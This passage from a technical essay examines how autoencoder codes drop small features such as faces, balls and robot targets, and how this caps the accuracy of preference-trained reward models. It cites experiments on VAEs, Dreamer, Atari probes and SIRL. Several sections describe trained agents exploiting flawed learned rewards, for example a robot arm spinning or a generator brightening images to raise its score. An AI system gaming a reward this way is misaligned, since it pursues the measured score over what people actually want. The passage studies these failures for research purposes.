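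Wang and Ziyin raised β step by step in a nonlinear VAE that generated images of digits from five numbers. With all five in use, the images were sharp and varied. They became blurrier and more alike as more of the numbers collapsed, and once all five had collapsed, the decoder always produced the same image.

### Image generators limit the code in other ways

The information penalty is tiny in most VAEs built for image generators. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives its weight in a standard latent-diffusion autoencoder as about one millionth, and explains that it mainly stops the code's variance from growing too large. *Lost in Latent Space* (2025) describes the penalty as weak regularisation more than a proper variational objective.

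Measurements of the code's noise in *SpeeDiff* (2026) support this. The noise had a typical standard deviation of about 0.001 at a weight of one millionth and about 0.34 at a weight of one ten-thousandth. A collapsed number would have a standard deviation of 1. Weights from different papers are only roughly comparable, because some designers sum the pixel error and others average it.

Larger penalties still cause collapse in current systems. *CLDRoute* (2026) compresses maps of wiring congestion on computer chips into a code with eight channels. Only three channels stayed active when the penalty's weight was 0.02. All eight stayed active after the designers cut the weight to 0.005, phased it in gradually and exempted a small amount of information from the penalty.

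With a weight of one millionth, the size of the code is the main limit. A 512-by-512 colour picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each position, which reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. Each position covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so a face 24 pixels across gets about nine positions, or 36 numbers for 1,728 pixel values.

The grid reserves those 36 numbers for the face's part of the picture, so they can't be used for the sky. The three-direction example, where overall brightness and the face share one limited capacity, therefore exaggerates the competition between distant parts of an image. But the encoder applies the same weights at every position, and small faces fill few of the blocks in a typical photo collection, so training mostly fits the four channels to more common content, such as walls and foliage, though adding channels would ease this limit.

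These autoencoders are also trained on more than pixel error. According to *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026), the Stable Diffusion autoencoder was trained on absolute pixel error plus a perceptual loss, which compares the features that another trained network computes from the image and its copy. Many designs add an adversarial loss, which penalises the decoder when a second network can tell its copies from real images. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* finds that, for a given β, VAEs store less information as these losses gain weight. When the total amount of information is held fixed, VAEs trained with more weight on these losses spread it more evenly across the code. Storing less information hurts a weak feature, but spreading it more evenly may help, so the net effect on a small face is hard to predict.

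An adversarial loss also encourages the decoder to invent sharp detail where the original detail was lost, because a grey average is easy to recognise as fake. *The unification of representation learning and generative modelling* (2025) describes latent-diffusion decoders as regenerating fine local detail that the code leaves out. A sharp face in the reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the code describes that particular face.

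Some newer designs again explicitly limit how much information the code can hold. *Unified Latents (UL)* (2026), from Google DeepMind, trains its codes with an interpretable bound on the number of bits they contain. The water-level argument may apply more directly to these codes, although their decoders are not trained on plain squared error.

### Discrete codes have a fixed ceiling

Some autoencoders use vector quantisation, which replaces the list of numbers at each position with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. With K entries, a position can carry at most log₂ K bits, or 14 bits for a codebook of 16,384. A VAE can use more information for a complicated patch if doing so reduces pixel error enough to lower the total loss, but a discrete code can't exceed its limit even when more bits would greatly reduce the error.

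In practice, these codes can lose weak directions even when the ceiling leaves room for them. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, trained VQGAN, a widely used image autoencoder with a discrete code, and found that its codebook varied along only three to five effective dimensions. A bigger codebook did little to help. They explain that strong directions are learned first and raise the water level as they grow. Weak directions that are still small then fall below it, stop growing and, in the linear model, never recover.

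The remedy is to train the network as a plain autoencoder first and switch on the codebook once the weaker directions have had time to develop. This raised the effective dimension to between 17 and 19 and cut a standard measure of the statistical difference between copies and originals by 17 to 35 percent.

It is less certain that the extra dimensions include features as weak as the face. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues define effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to cover 99 percent of the variance. If a code kept the example's three directions at their original scale, brightness and colour balance would cover 99 percent, so its effective dimension would be two with or without the face.

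## How a missing feature turns into errors in the learned utility

When the two street pictures have the same code, every reward model that takes it as input gives each picture a 50 percent chance of winning, however many people choose the intact face. Each choice adds 0.69 to the loss, and changing the reward model's weights can't reduce that. A larger reward model wouldn't help, and neither would adding the prompt to its input, because both pictures have the same prompt.

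This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It holds that processing a signal can't add information about whatever produced the signal. Write I(X; Y) for the information that X carries about Y. For a new pair of pictures, people's choice depends on the pictures, the encoder computes the codes from the pictures, and the reward model computes the scores from the codes. Therefore

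I(scores; choice) ≤ I(codes; choice) ≤ I(pictures; choice)

With enough comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the scores can contain nearly as much of the relevant information as the codes do, but they can't recover information from the pictures that the codes left out.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Most pairs of pictures also differ in brightness and colour balance, so a reward model without the face can still beat guessing. The three-direction example shows by how much. Suppose the features follow bell curves and people always choose the picture with the higher utility. Brightness and colour balance account for 17 percent of the variance in utility, so the retained part of utility has a correlation of √0.17 = 0.41 with the whole. The best available score is the retained part itself. It picks the right picture whenever the gap in the retained part has the same sign as the gap in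 total utility. With a correlation of ρ, the chance of this is

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

which is 63 percent for ρ = 0.41. The formula rearranges a relation from 1909 by Richard Greiner, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) uses to convert one measure of correlation into another.

Picking the better street picture from brightness and colour balance is about as reliable as guessing which of two men is taller by choosing the one with the taller father. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, cites data from 1896 in which fathers' and sons' heights had a correlation of 0.40. At that correlation, the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63 percent of the time.

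Even small losses of utility variance lower the ceiling noticeably. A code that kept brightness and the face would retain 92 percent of the variance but have a ceiling of 91 percent. Retaining 98 percent gives a ceiling of 95 percent.

The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions. Accuracy would be higher on pairs chosen to differ mainly in brightness, and lower if the people comparing the pictures made mistakes.

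### Why it looks like disagreement

Everyone in the example agrees about every pair, but in the codes the same difference in brightness and colour balance sometimes goes with a win and sometimes with a loss, as it would if people's choices were inconsistent.

The Bradley-Terry model fits these data well because it allows for inconsistency. When the retained features favour picture A by one point of utility, A wins 77 percent of the time, because the faces can still reverse the result. A logistic curve with suitably scaled scores predicts 78 percent, and it is within about one percentage point of the true rate at every other utility gap. The model would therefore pass a calibration check.

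An accuracy of 63 percent would also look normal on some standard datasets. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that two people agree on 65.3 percent of ImageReward pairs. On the same dataset, Su and colleagues found that four widely used reward models were between 61.6 and 66.8 percent accurate.

The rate at which people agree with each other isn't enough to determine how much a reward model can improve. Suppose two people agree on 65.3 percent of pairs, and a perfect model always predicts the majority's choice. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the model will match a single person's choice 65 percent of the time. If every pair divides people to the same degree, it will match 78 percent of the time. A reward model with 66 percent accuracy could therefore be close to the best possible score or more than ten points below it.

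The problem would be easier to notice where people agree more. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs, and any two of them agreed on 83.8 percent of the pairs where both stated a preference. *HPSv3* (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge most pairs and trained only on those with more than 95 percent confidence. A model that scored 63 percent on pairs like these would clearly be missing something. But many datasets don't have repeated judgements for their training pairs. In the *Human Preference Score v2* training set, for example, one annotator ranked each group of images.

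### What the scores average over

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat annotator noise and missing features as one mathematical problem. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is absent from the reward model's input. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also connects Bradley-Terry training to this rule.

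Ranking by Borda count agrees with ranking by average utility if the missing part of utility varies independently and in the same way for every code. The three-direction example meets this condition, so its reward model makes mistakes about individual pictures but is right on average about pictures with a given brightness and colour balance.

The condition fails if the missing feature matters more for some codes than for others. Suppose the code records whether a street has a passer-by, but not whether the passer-by's face is intact. An empty street has a utility of 0. A street with a passer-by has a utility of 1 if the face is intact, which happens 60 percent of the time, and −5 if it is ruined. Its average utility is −1.4, but people prefer it to an empty street in 60 percent of comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. A generator trained on that reward would add passers-by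 and make its pictures worse on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has.

They also trained reward models that output a range of utilities for each option instead of a single score, and tested them on comparisons of chatbot answers that some annotators had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The text explained 89 percent of the variation in utility when they trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77 percent when they trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53 percent when they mixed the two without labelling which was which. The method can therefore detect that something is missing, but it can't distinguish a missing property of the output from a difference between annotators.

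### Four ways to get a feature wrong

A reward model can ignore smeared faces even when the encoder has kept them. Four different faults can produce similar mistakes:

| Fault | What happens to the face | Would more comparisons of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the code | Intact and smeared faces give the same code | No |
| Hard to read | The codes differ, but only a complicated function of the code recovers the face's condition | Perhaps, with a flexible enough reward model |
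| Readable but unused | A simple function would recover it, but the compared pictures rarely differ in it | Slowly |
| Wrongly weighted | The score responds to the face too much, too little or in the wrong direction | Not if the new pairs have the same bias |

Only a feature that is absent from the code sets a limit on performance that no reward model can exceed. Attributing a reward model's mistakes to the encoder therefore requires separate tests of the code itself.

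HPSv3 became worse at matching images to captions during fine-tuning, and the comparisons seem to be the cause. Su and colleagues point out that the two images in an ordinary preference pair often differ in style, flaws and faithfulness to the prompt at once, so a reward model can predict many choices from style alone.

They then trained a smaller model on ordinary pairs plus about 37,000 that each matched one image with a correct and an incorrect prompt. Style couldn't decide these pairs, because the image was the same. The new model predicted human choices about as well as HPSv3 (66.3 versus 66.8 percent) and was much better at matching images to captions. This suggests that training on ordinary pairs did too little to make HPSv3 use abilities its backbone already had. But fine-tuning also changed that backbone, so some of the information may also have become harder to extract.

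### Stand-ins for the missing feature

When a feature is missing, the reward model attributes its effect to the remaining features that correlated with it in the training pairs. Suppose the code still contains only brightness and colour balance, but bright pictures now tend to have intact faces, with a correlation of 0.6. Brightness then predicts part of the face's effect on utility. The best-fitting weight on brightness rises from its true value of 0.1 to 0.29, and the accuracy ceiling rises from 63 to 78 percent.

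A reward model can learn a correlated feature instead of the real one even when the real one is available. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube was always the same colour in training. On the task of pulling the larger cube, a standard image-based reward model ranked every held-out pair correctly, but only 5.3 percent after the researchers swapped the colours. It had learned the colour, although the sizes were visible in every image.

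In a version that used measurements instead of images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons of the same kind per task improved the standard models only marginally. More varied comparisons helped. When Hwang and colleagues trained one image-based model on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, accuracy on the colour-swapped pulling task rose to 58.7 percent. Adding a stated reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", and training the model to rely on it raised accuracy to 98 percent.

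### Accurate rewards that trained bad robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how such errors affect a robot's behaviour, using simulated tasks with a known true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

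For each task, they recorded 324 attempts by a skilled controller, with varying amounts of random movement mixed in. They used the true reward to decide all 52,326 comparisons between these attempts and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the results. Then they trained a new controller on the learned reward. In this first experiment, the reward model received every feature it needed.

| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
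|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing controllers higher than the successful ones, so the rewards were at fault, not the controllers' training. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the recorded attempts, and spinning made the arm move much faster. In Feeding, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward was higher when the spoon moved further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head.

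Tien and colleagues also withheld information about the food from the reward model in a version of Feeding where the learned reward had worked well, and success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The reward model had put extra weight on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, and on a joint angle and two components of the arm's movement that did not affect the true reward.

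A controller trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without the food information. The robot could therefore feed the person without it, but the reward model needed it to learn the right goal. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles an encoder discarding a feature.

Removing features also sometimes helped. In Reacher, the robot did better as the researchers removed more irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds. This supports compression, because a code that drops irrelevant features leaves fewer possible stand-ins. But an autoencoder drops features according to their effect on pixel error, so it may keep an irrelevant feature such as overall brightness, which can have a large effect.

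Itch Scratching shows that a reward model can fail even when a feature is present, if that feature is hard to extract. The reward model's inputs included all the positions and forces needed to work out whether the robot had scratched the itch, but more data and a larger network didn't solve the problem. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one feature recording whether a scratch had happened.

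These experiments used lists of measurements instead of autoencoder codes, and a formula instead of human judges. They show how much damage losing an important feature can do, but not how often encoders lose one. The damage also didn't always occur. In HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward model trained on the most comparisons correctly scored the good controller above the bad one.

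### When a correlated feature is enough

Losing a feature may do little harm if a correlated one remains. In the brightness example, the stand-in raises accuracy from 63 to 78 percent, and this gain holds as long as new pictures resemble the training pictures. The stand-in also helps under mild selection. If a designer generates several pictures from the same source and keeps the one with the highest score, the average gain in utility is 77 percent of what a perfectly accurate score would achieve.

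That calculation assumes that the relation between brightness and faces stays linear. Choosing from more candidates favours more extreme pictures, and very bright ones may be overexposed, with bleached faces. The training pairs would contain few such pictures.

Optimisation can also break the correlation, because a generator can learn to brighten its pictures without improving the faces. The reward model's accuracy falls from 78 to 62 percent if brightness and face quality become unrelated, and to 44 percent, which is worse than guessing, if the correlation reverses. Even a small change, raising brightness by 2 points and lowering colour balance by 1, increases the learned score by 0.28 but lowers true utility by 0.1.

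The objection is stronger when the two features have a common cause and the generator can't vary them separately. If blur always affects the whole picture, a sharp background guarantees a sharp face, so a code that keeps only the background's sharpness loses little. An intact face and a bright picture have no such common cause.

Designers can collect new comparisons as the outputs change. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, adding comparisons of 10 new attempts each time, but the robot's performance stayed poor. In the brightness example, new comparisons would work better because they would return the weight on brightness to its true value of 0.1. But the code would still lack the face, so accuracy could rise only to the original ceiling of 63 percent.

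## Small objects in games and robot tasks

Missing features are easier to study in games and simulated robot tasks than in photographs, where nobody can list every feature that might affect people's choices. The program that draws the screen stores the position of every ball, paddle and target, so researchers can check whether a code contains a particular object and whether an agent that relies on the code fails when the object is missing from it. Most of these experiments train agents on the task score instead of human comparisons, so they are better evidence about what codes lack than about what a reward model would learn from those codes.

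### Missing road tiles and vanishing balls

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one VAE on frames from a car-racing game and another on frames from the shooting game Doom. The racing VAE reduced each frame from 12,288 numbers to 32. Players score by visiting as many track tiles as possible, but the VAE failed to reproduce the tiles on the road. The Doom VAE reproduced the detailed brick pattern on the side walls, which doesn't affect play, but could get the number of monsters wrong.

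The two networks were trained on different games, so neither kept bricks at the expense of tiles. The missing details also did little harm to the agents' performance. The racing agent, using a second network that predicted future codes, averaged 906 points, where 900 counts as solving the game. The Doom agent survived for an average of 1,092 time steps, against a target of 750.

The racing agent probably needed to know where the road was more than it needed to see individual tiles, and the game supplied the score during training. A reward model that had to work out the score from the code would have needed the tiles. Similarly, the reward model in Tien and colleagues' feeding task needed information about the food that the robot did not need.

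Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, studied how to learn rewards from recordings of expert play. They wanted to compress each frame into a short code so that a few recordings would be enough. But many standard autoencoders lost the position of the ball or paddle, and the object often vanished from the decoded frame.

Their solution, the pixel-class autoencoder, relies on the fact that simple video games use only a few colours. For each pixel, the decoder predicts the probability of several classes, which correspond to types of object, instead of a single grey value. Each class k has a typical grey value μₖ and a spread σₖ, which the network also learns. The loss for a pixel with grey value x is

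loss = − log Σ πₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

where πₖ is the predicted probability of class k, N is the height of that class's bell curve at x, and the sum runs over the classes.

Contrast matters much less when the decoder predicts pixel classes instead of grey values. Suppose the background has a grey value of 0.3. Painting background over a ball with a value of 0.5 adds a squared error of 0.04 per pixel, while doing the same to a ball with a value of 0.9 adds 0.36. With pixel classes whose grey values don't overlap, the loss depends on the probability given to the correct class. If the decoder gives the ball class a probability of 1 percent at a ball pixel, the loss is 4.6 higher than at 100 percent, whether the ball is dim or bright. A small ball is still at a disadvantage because it covers few pixels.

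On frames from Pong, the pixel-class autoencoder reproduced the moving ball much more sharply than a conventional autoencoder did. In one example, the ball almost disappeared from the conventional autoencoder's output. Their squared errors were similar, so this usual measure of reconstruction would not have revealed the difference.

The benefit for reward learning is less clear. In Catcher, a game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, agents did about as well with rewards learned from raw frames as from the code. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained with either reward scored some points but far fewer than the expert's 400. Tucker and colleagues didn't test rewards learned from a conventional autoencoder's code, so their experiments don't measure how much a learned reward would suffer if the code omitted the ball.

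### What probes find in Atari codes

A decoder can fail to draw something the code contains, so a decoded frame is an imperfect guide to the code. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) tested the codes directly in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They used the source code of 22 Atari games to find where each game stores facts such as the ball's position, which gave them 308 labelled variables. They then trained several encoders without labels, froze them, and trained a linear probe to predict each variable from the encoder's 256-number code.

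One encoder belonged to a VAE, and another to a network that predicted the pixels of the next frame. A third, called ST-DIM, was contrastive. It learned to match the codes of a frame and of small patches within it to patches of the next frame, and to tell these apart from patches of other frames. The comparison also included an encoder with random weights and one trained directly on the labels.

The table shows the average F1 score, which measures classification accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing the most common value scored between 0.12 and 0.14 in these categories.

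| Type of variable | Random weights | VAE | Next-frame pixels | ST-DIM | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and other displays | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

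For small objects such as balls and missiles, training the VAE was no better than leaving its weights random. Anand and colleagues suggest that a network trained to model every pixel is penalized only slightly for getting the few pixels of a small object wrong. A ball of 8 pixels, for example, would cover about 0.02 percent of an Atari frame.

The VAE's scores only weakly support this explanation, because the VAE did no better than random weights on most of the larger objects either. The next-frame network is more informative because it also learned from pixel errors but clearly did better than random weights in every category. It trailed ST-DIM by 0.20 on small objects and by only 0.05 to 0.11 on everything else, as the explanation predicts.

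ST-DIM's advantage came partly from matching patches. A version that matched only whole frames scored 0.37 on small objects. When each patch contributes its own term to the loss, a ball competes for representation only with whatever else is in its patch.

The gap between the two pixel-trained networks also shows that pixel error alone doesn't determine the result. Averaged over all the variables in Pong, the VAE scored 0.09, about the same as guessing, while the next-frame network scored 0.70. Predicting the next frame may lead a network to encode moving objects, or the VAE's information penalty may have removed them. The study did not vary the penalty, so its results can't separate these explanations. A low score on a linear probe could also mean either that the ball is missing from the code or that it is there but hard to read.

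### Robots that lose their targets

*Dreaming* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) examined what happens to an agent when its encoder misses an object. The work started from Dreamer, a system that learns to control simulated robots from images. Dreamer trains a VAE-like encoder along with a network that predicts how the code will change after each action, and then trains a controller on the predicted codes. Okada and Taniguchi call Dreamer's characteristic failure "object vanishing", in which small or thin objects disappear from the reconstructions or appear in the wrong place.

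Dreaming replaces the decoder with a contrastive loss. The encoder learns codes that predict which image will come next, and the training program crops the images at random so that the network can't match them by superficial details. The table compares the systems with and without the decoder on tasks with a maximum score of 1,000.

| Task | Dreamer (reconstruction) | Dreaming (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|
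| Reacher, easy version | 947 | 905 |
| Reacher, hard version | 8 | 868 |
| Finger-turn, easy version | 689 | 661 |
| Finger-turn, hard version | 264 | 752 |
| Cup-catch | 698 | 925 |

In Reacher, an arm must bring its tip to a target. Dreamer did slightly better than Dreaming on the easy versions of Reacher and Finger-turn, where the key objects are large enough for the autoencoder to capture, but it almost always failed on the hard version of Reacher. A smaller target also demands more precise control, but Dreaming's score of 868 shows that the task was possible. Okada and Taniguchi also designed a task that involves inserting a millimetre-sized connector into a socket. Dreamer scored 169 on it and Dreaming scored 629.

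The results varied a lot between runs, and there were only four runs per task, but the difference on hard Reacher is too large to be an accident. Dreamer's encoder learns from reconstruction and reward prediction together, so it failed to represent the target even though its training signal included some evidence that the target mattered. A reward model built on a frozen autoencoder would lack even that evidence, because the encoder's training would be finished before reward learning began.

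With a simpler contrastive loss in place of the decoder, Dreamer scored only 115 on hard Reacher. Dreaming scored 11 without random cropping. The improvement therefore depended on how the encoder was trained, not just on removing pixel reconstruction.

### Size matters relative to the background

DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer, often handles small objects well when the rest of the picture is simple. Burchi and Timofte (2024) compared it with MuDreamer, which learns its representation by predicting rewards, future scores and the robot's own actions instead of pixels. In the Cup-catch task, where a robot has to swing a small ball into a cup, DreamerV3 scored 957 and MuDreamer 931 on the usual plain background.

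Burchi and Timofte then replaced the background with videos of driving cars. DreamerV3's score on Cup-catch fell to 28, slightly below the 32 from random actions, while MuDreamer still scored 905. The ball was the same size in both conditions, but the video gave the autoencoder far more pixel variation to encode. In terms of the water-level argument, the ball now had to share the autoencoder's capacity with much stronger directions.

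Larger objects can also disappear from reconstructions. When a video background was added to a task where a two-legged robot runs, DreamerV3's reconstructions showed details of the video but left out the robot's body, and its score fell from 758 to 79. Across all 20 tasks with video backgrounds, DreamerV3 averaged 84, compared with 517 for MuDreamer.

This comparison favours MuDreamer because its encoder learned from the true reward, which isn't available when researchers are collecting comparisons to learn what people want. MuDreamer also benefited from predicting the robot's actions, which doesn't require knowing the reward. Without action prediction, its average on plain backgrounds fell from 785 to 648.

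Brown and colleagues trained their Atari codes on a mix of tasks that also included predicting actions. This may help explain why their Breakout player did so well in a game that depends on a small ball. The VAE loss alone probably doesn't explain it, because Anand and colleagues' VAE encoded small objects poorly.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, measured the competition between object and background more directly. They drew a geometric shape at random positions, trained DreamerV3 on the images without any reward, and used probes to read the shape's properties from the code. On a plain background, the probe identified which of four shapes was present 99.9 percent of the time. When random video frames filled the background, accuracy fell to 69.4 percent, though the probe could still read the shape's size 98.9 percent of the time.

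In the next test, each picture contained a large and a small shape. The probe identified the small shape only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. After DreamerV3 had predicted 15 steps ahead without seeing new images, the probe did no better than guessing. With the paper's own system, which reconstructs only the regions that a separate attention network selects, the probe was 99 percent accurate at first and about 92 percent accurate after 15 steps.

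DreamerV3's latent code still recorded the positions of both shapes precisely, but it contained little about what kind of object the small one was. Burgess and colleagues' VAE also encoded position before shape, probably for the same reason. Drawing a circle in place of a small square adds error only at the corners. A reward model trained on such a code could learn that people want the object on the left, but it could hardly learn that they want the object to be a square.

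Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small size alone hurts performance. They redrew two robots, a running cheetah and a walking figure, at half their usual height and width, a quarter of the area. On plain backgrounds, DreamerV3 and the new system scored about the same as with the full-sized robots. With video backgrounds, every system they tested did worse than before, including one without a decoder. On the walking task with random video frames, the new system's score fell from about 850 to 350.

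The plain-background results suggest that an encoder with spare capacity can represent a fairly small object well enough to control it, so this test doesn't support a simple rule that autoencoders miss small objects. However, even half-sized robots are much larger than a ball or a target. The failures with video backgrounds also affected a system without reconstruction, so the images themselves cause some of the difficulty.

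### Features that other encoders lose

An advantage of pixel reconstruction is that every visible feature contributes something to the loss. Burchi and Timofte describe it as essential to Dreamer's performance, even though they set out to replace it. Dreamer's original developers tried a contrastive loss and found that it made the system much worse. When Okada and Taniguchi repeated the comparison, the simple contrastive loss lowered the score from 947 to 183 on easy Reacher and from 955 to 483 on a walking task.

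Even the improved loss in Dreaming discarded an important feature, the floor. Dreaming did worse than Dreamer on three of the four tasks that involved walking, running or hopping. In those three tasks, the camera follows the robot, so the robot stays in the middle of the picture and its speed shows only in the movement of the background. The contrastive encoder could tell images apart by the robot's posture alone, so the loss did little to make it encode the floor. When Okada and Taniguchi trained a separate decoder on the encoder's codes for the running cheetah, the decoded pictures lacked the checkered floor pattern.

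The floor has high pixel variance and is also useful. It covers a large area and changes a lot as the robot moves, so an autoencoder encodes it, and it shows how fast the robot is moving. If people preferred faster running, a reward model would need that information, and a reconstruction-trained code would be the better choice.

Contrastive encoders show a similar weakness in the Atari game Boxing, where they can match neighbouring frames almost perfectly by using the on-screen round clock. One such encoder, CPC, scored 0.79 on the clock, but only 0.19 and 0.04 on the player's horizontal and vertical position. The next-frame network scored lower on the clock (0.27) but higher on the player's position (0.54 and 0.43). ST-DIM encoded both the clock and the boxers fairly well because it had to match patches that didn't contain the clock. Anand and colleagues conclude that the contrastive and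 next-frame approaches complement each other and suggest combining them.

Zhang and colleagues found another failure in their own system. Its attention network learns mainly from things the robot's actions change, and in Reacher the target never moves. With a continuous video in the background, the system scored 391, while plain DreamerV3 scored 881. Adding reward prediction raised the new system's score to 789. When the background was a random sequence of frames, the new system scored 690 and DreamerV3 scored 450.

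DreamerV3's 881 also contrasts with the 154 that Burchi and Timofte measured on easy Reacher with video backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues trained for three times as many steps and used different videos, which may explain much of the difference. How much damage reconstruction causes evidently depends on the details of the experiment, even within one task and one family of systems.

### Asking people which movements are alike

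The experiments so far test whether an agent can do a task. *SIRL* comes closest to directly testing whether a code helps a reward model learn preferences. Its premise is that people should teach a robot which features matter before they tell it what they want. One person may want the robot to carry a mug close to the table in case it slips, while another may want it well above the table. Both care about the mug's height, so one code could serve both.

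The method collects similarity queries, in which a person watches three robot movements and picks the two most alike. Two movements might look very different but both keep the mug close to the table and far from a laptop. If the person groups them together, the encoder should give them similar codes.

Write P₁ and P₂ for the two similar movements, N for the other one, and d for the squared distance between two codes. The encoder learns by minimising a triplet loss, summed over all the queries:

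loss = max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

The loss is zero once the distance between the similar movements, P₁ and P₂, is at least α less than the distance from either one to N. Suppose α is 1, P₁ and P₂ are 2 apart, and N is 2.5 from P₁ and 4 from P₂. The first term is then 0.5 and the second is 0, so training moves P₁ towards P₂ and away from N. The loss has two terms because the person doesn't say which of the similar movements is the reference. After this stage, the researchers use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model, which takes the learned code as input, to ordinary comparisons.

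Two simulations tested the method, with a simulated person answering the queries. The first was a 5 by 5 grid containing two obstacles and a laptop, where 19 numbers described each movement. Four features mattered: the distances to the three objects and the robot's final angle. The second was a robot arm at a table with a person and a laptop. Each movement had 21 steps, and 97 numbers described the positions and rotations of the joints and objects at each step, for a total of 2,037 numbers.

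Because the true features were known, the researchers could measure feature prediction error, the error in predicting those features from the code. They also measured test preference accuracy, the share of new comparisons that a reward model built on the code predicts correctly. Overall, similarity queries produced codes that matched the true features better, and rewards that generalised better, than either label-free training or learning the features from preference comparisons. The researchers still describe the learned codes as far from perfect.

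The VAE's code was about as good as SIRL's in the grid world but did poorly on the robot arm. This is probably because the grid world's 19 numbers are nearly all positions, which directly give the distances to the objects, while the few features that matter to people are a much smaller part of the 2,037 numbers the VAE has to reproduce for the arm.

These inputs were lists of coordinates and angles, not pixels, so the arm result isn't evidence about objects that cover few pixels. It does support the general argument that a reconstruction loss doesn't favour the features people care about. VAEs can still be useful for this purpose, since SIRL can train an encoder as a VAE first and then refine it with similarity queries.

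The researchers also ran a study in which ten people answered similarity queries about the robot arm. They pooled the answers to train one shared code, then used that code to learn each person's preferences. The shared code improved the learned preferences by a statistically significant amount, but the effect was much smaller than in simulation. The researchers partly blame the interface, which made the arm's movements hard to analyse on a screen. Some participants also struggled to decide how much each feature should count towards similarity, so their answers may have reflected what they wanted the robot to do as well as what they noticed.

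## Faces, text and motion in image and video autoencoders

Unlike an Atari game, a photograph comes with no record of what it contains. Researchers can still check whether an autoencoder preserves text and faces by using software to read words and match faces before and after compression. People also tend to notice errors in these details.

### What people notice in generated images

Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation*, had annotators mark defects in 6,025 images from more than 20 generators. The annotators marked 27,507 regions, an average of 4.6 per image. Hands accounted for 46.8 percent of the marks and faces for 15.7 percent. Each mark was a circle with a radius one-twentieth of the image's height, so 4.6 of them would cover less than 4 percent of a square image.

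These counts measure where generators make mistakes but not how much people mind them. A better test is to repair the defects and ask people which version they prefer. Shen and colleagues built a system that finds defects and repaints only those regions. In a blind comparison, people preferred the retouched image 83.2 percent of the time and the original 6.6 percent. Changes to small parts of an image therefore decided most choices, though only five people took part and many of the images had obvious flaws.

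*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) provides evidence about which flaws draw people's attention. Participants wrote 34,675 comments explaining why they thought an image was AI-generated. They mentioned anatomical flaws more than their frequency in the images would suggest, and mentioned functional flaws, such as objects that could not work, less often, even though these were the most common kind. But the participants were looking for fakes, and people choosing a favourite image may care about other things.

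*VisionReward* (2024), a reward model that scores images and videos with a checklist, also treats these details separately. Its image checklist has dedicated questions about faces, hands and bodies, alongside questions about composition and colour. The video checklist has questions about letters and the smoothness of movement.

People agree more about where the defects are than about how bad an image is overall. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* compared overall ratings from 1 to 5 with having annotators paint over the defects they saw. A measure of disagreement between annotators fell from 62.2 percent with ratings to zero with painting. However, the painting score is the share of pixels marked, so it weights defects by area, as squared error does, and a small ruined face in a street scene would barely affect it.

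These studies support the assumption in the street example that a small face can outweigh much larger areas of a picture, but they don't show how often this happens.

### How TokBench scores text and faces

In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured how well autoencoders preserve text and faces. Their 6,000 text images came from eight existing collections, four of everyday scenes and four of documents such as receipts. They kept a word only if the text-recognition program PARSeq read it correctly in the original image, which left 76,126 pieces of text, mostly single words. For faces, they used 17,700 faces from 6,398 everyday photos, many showing several people.

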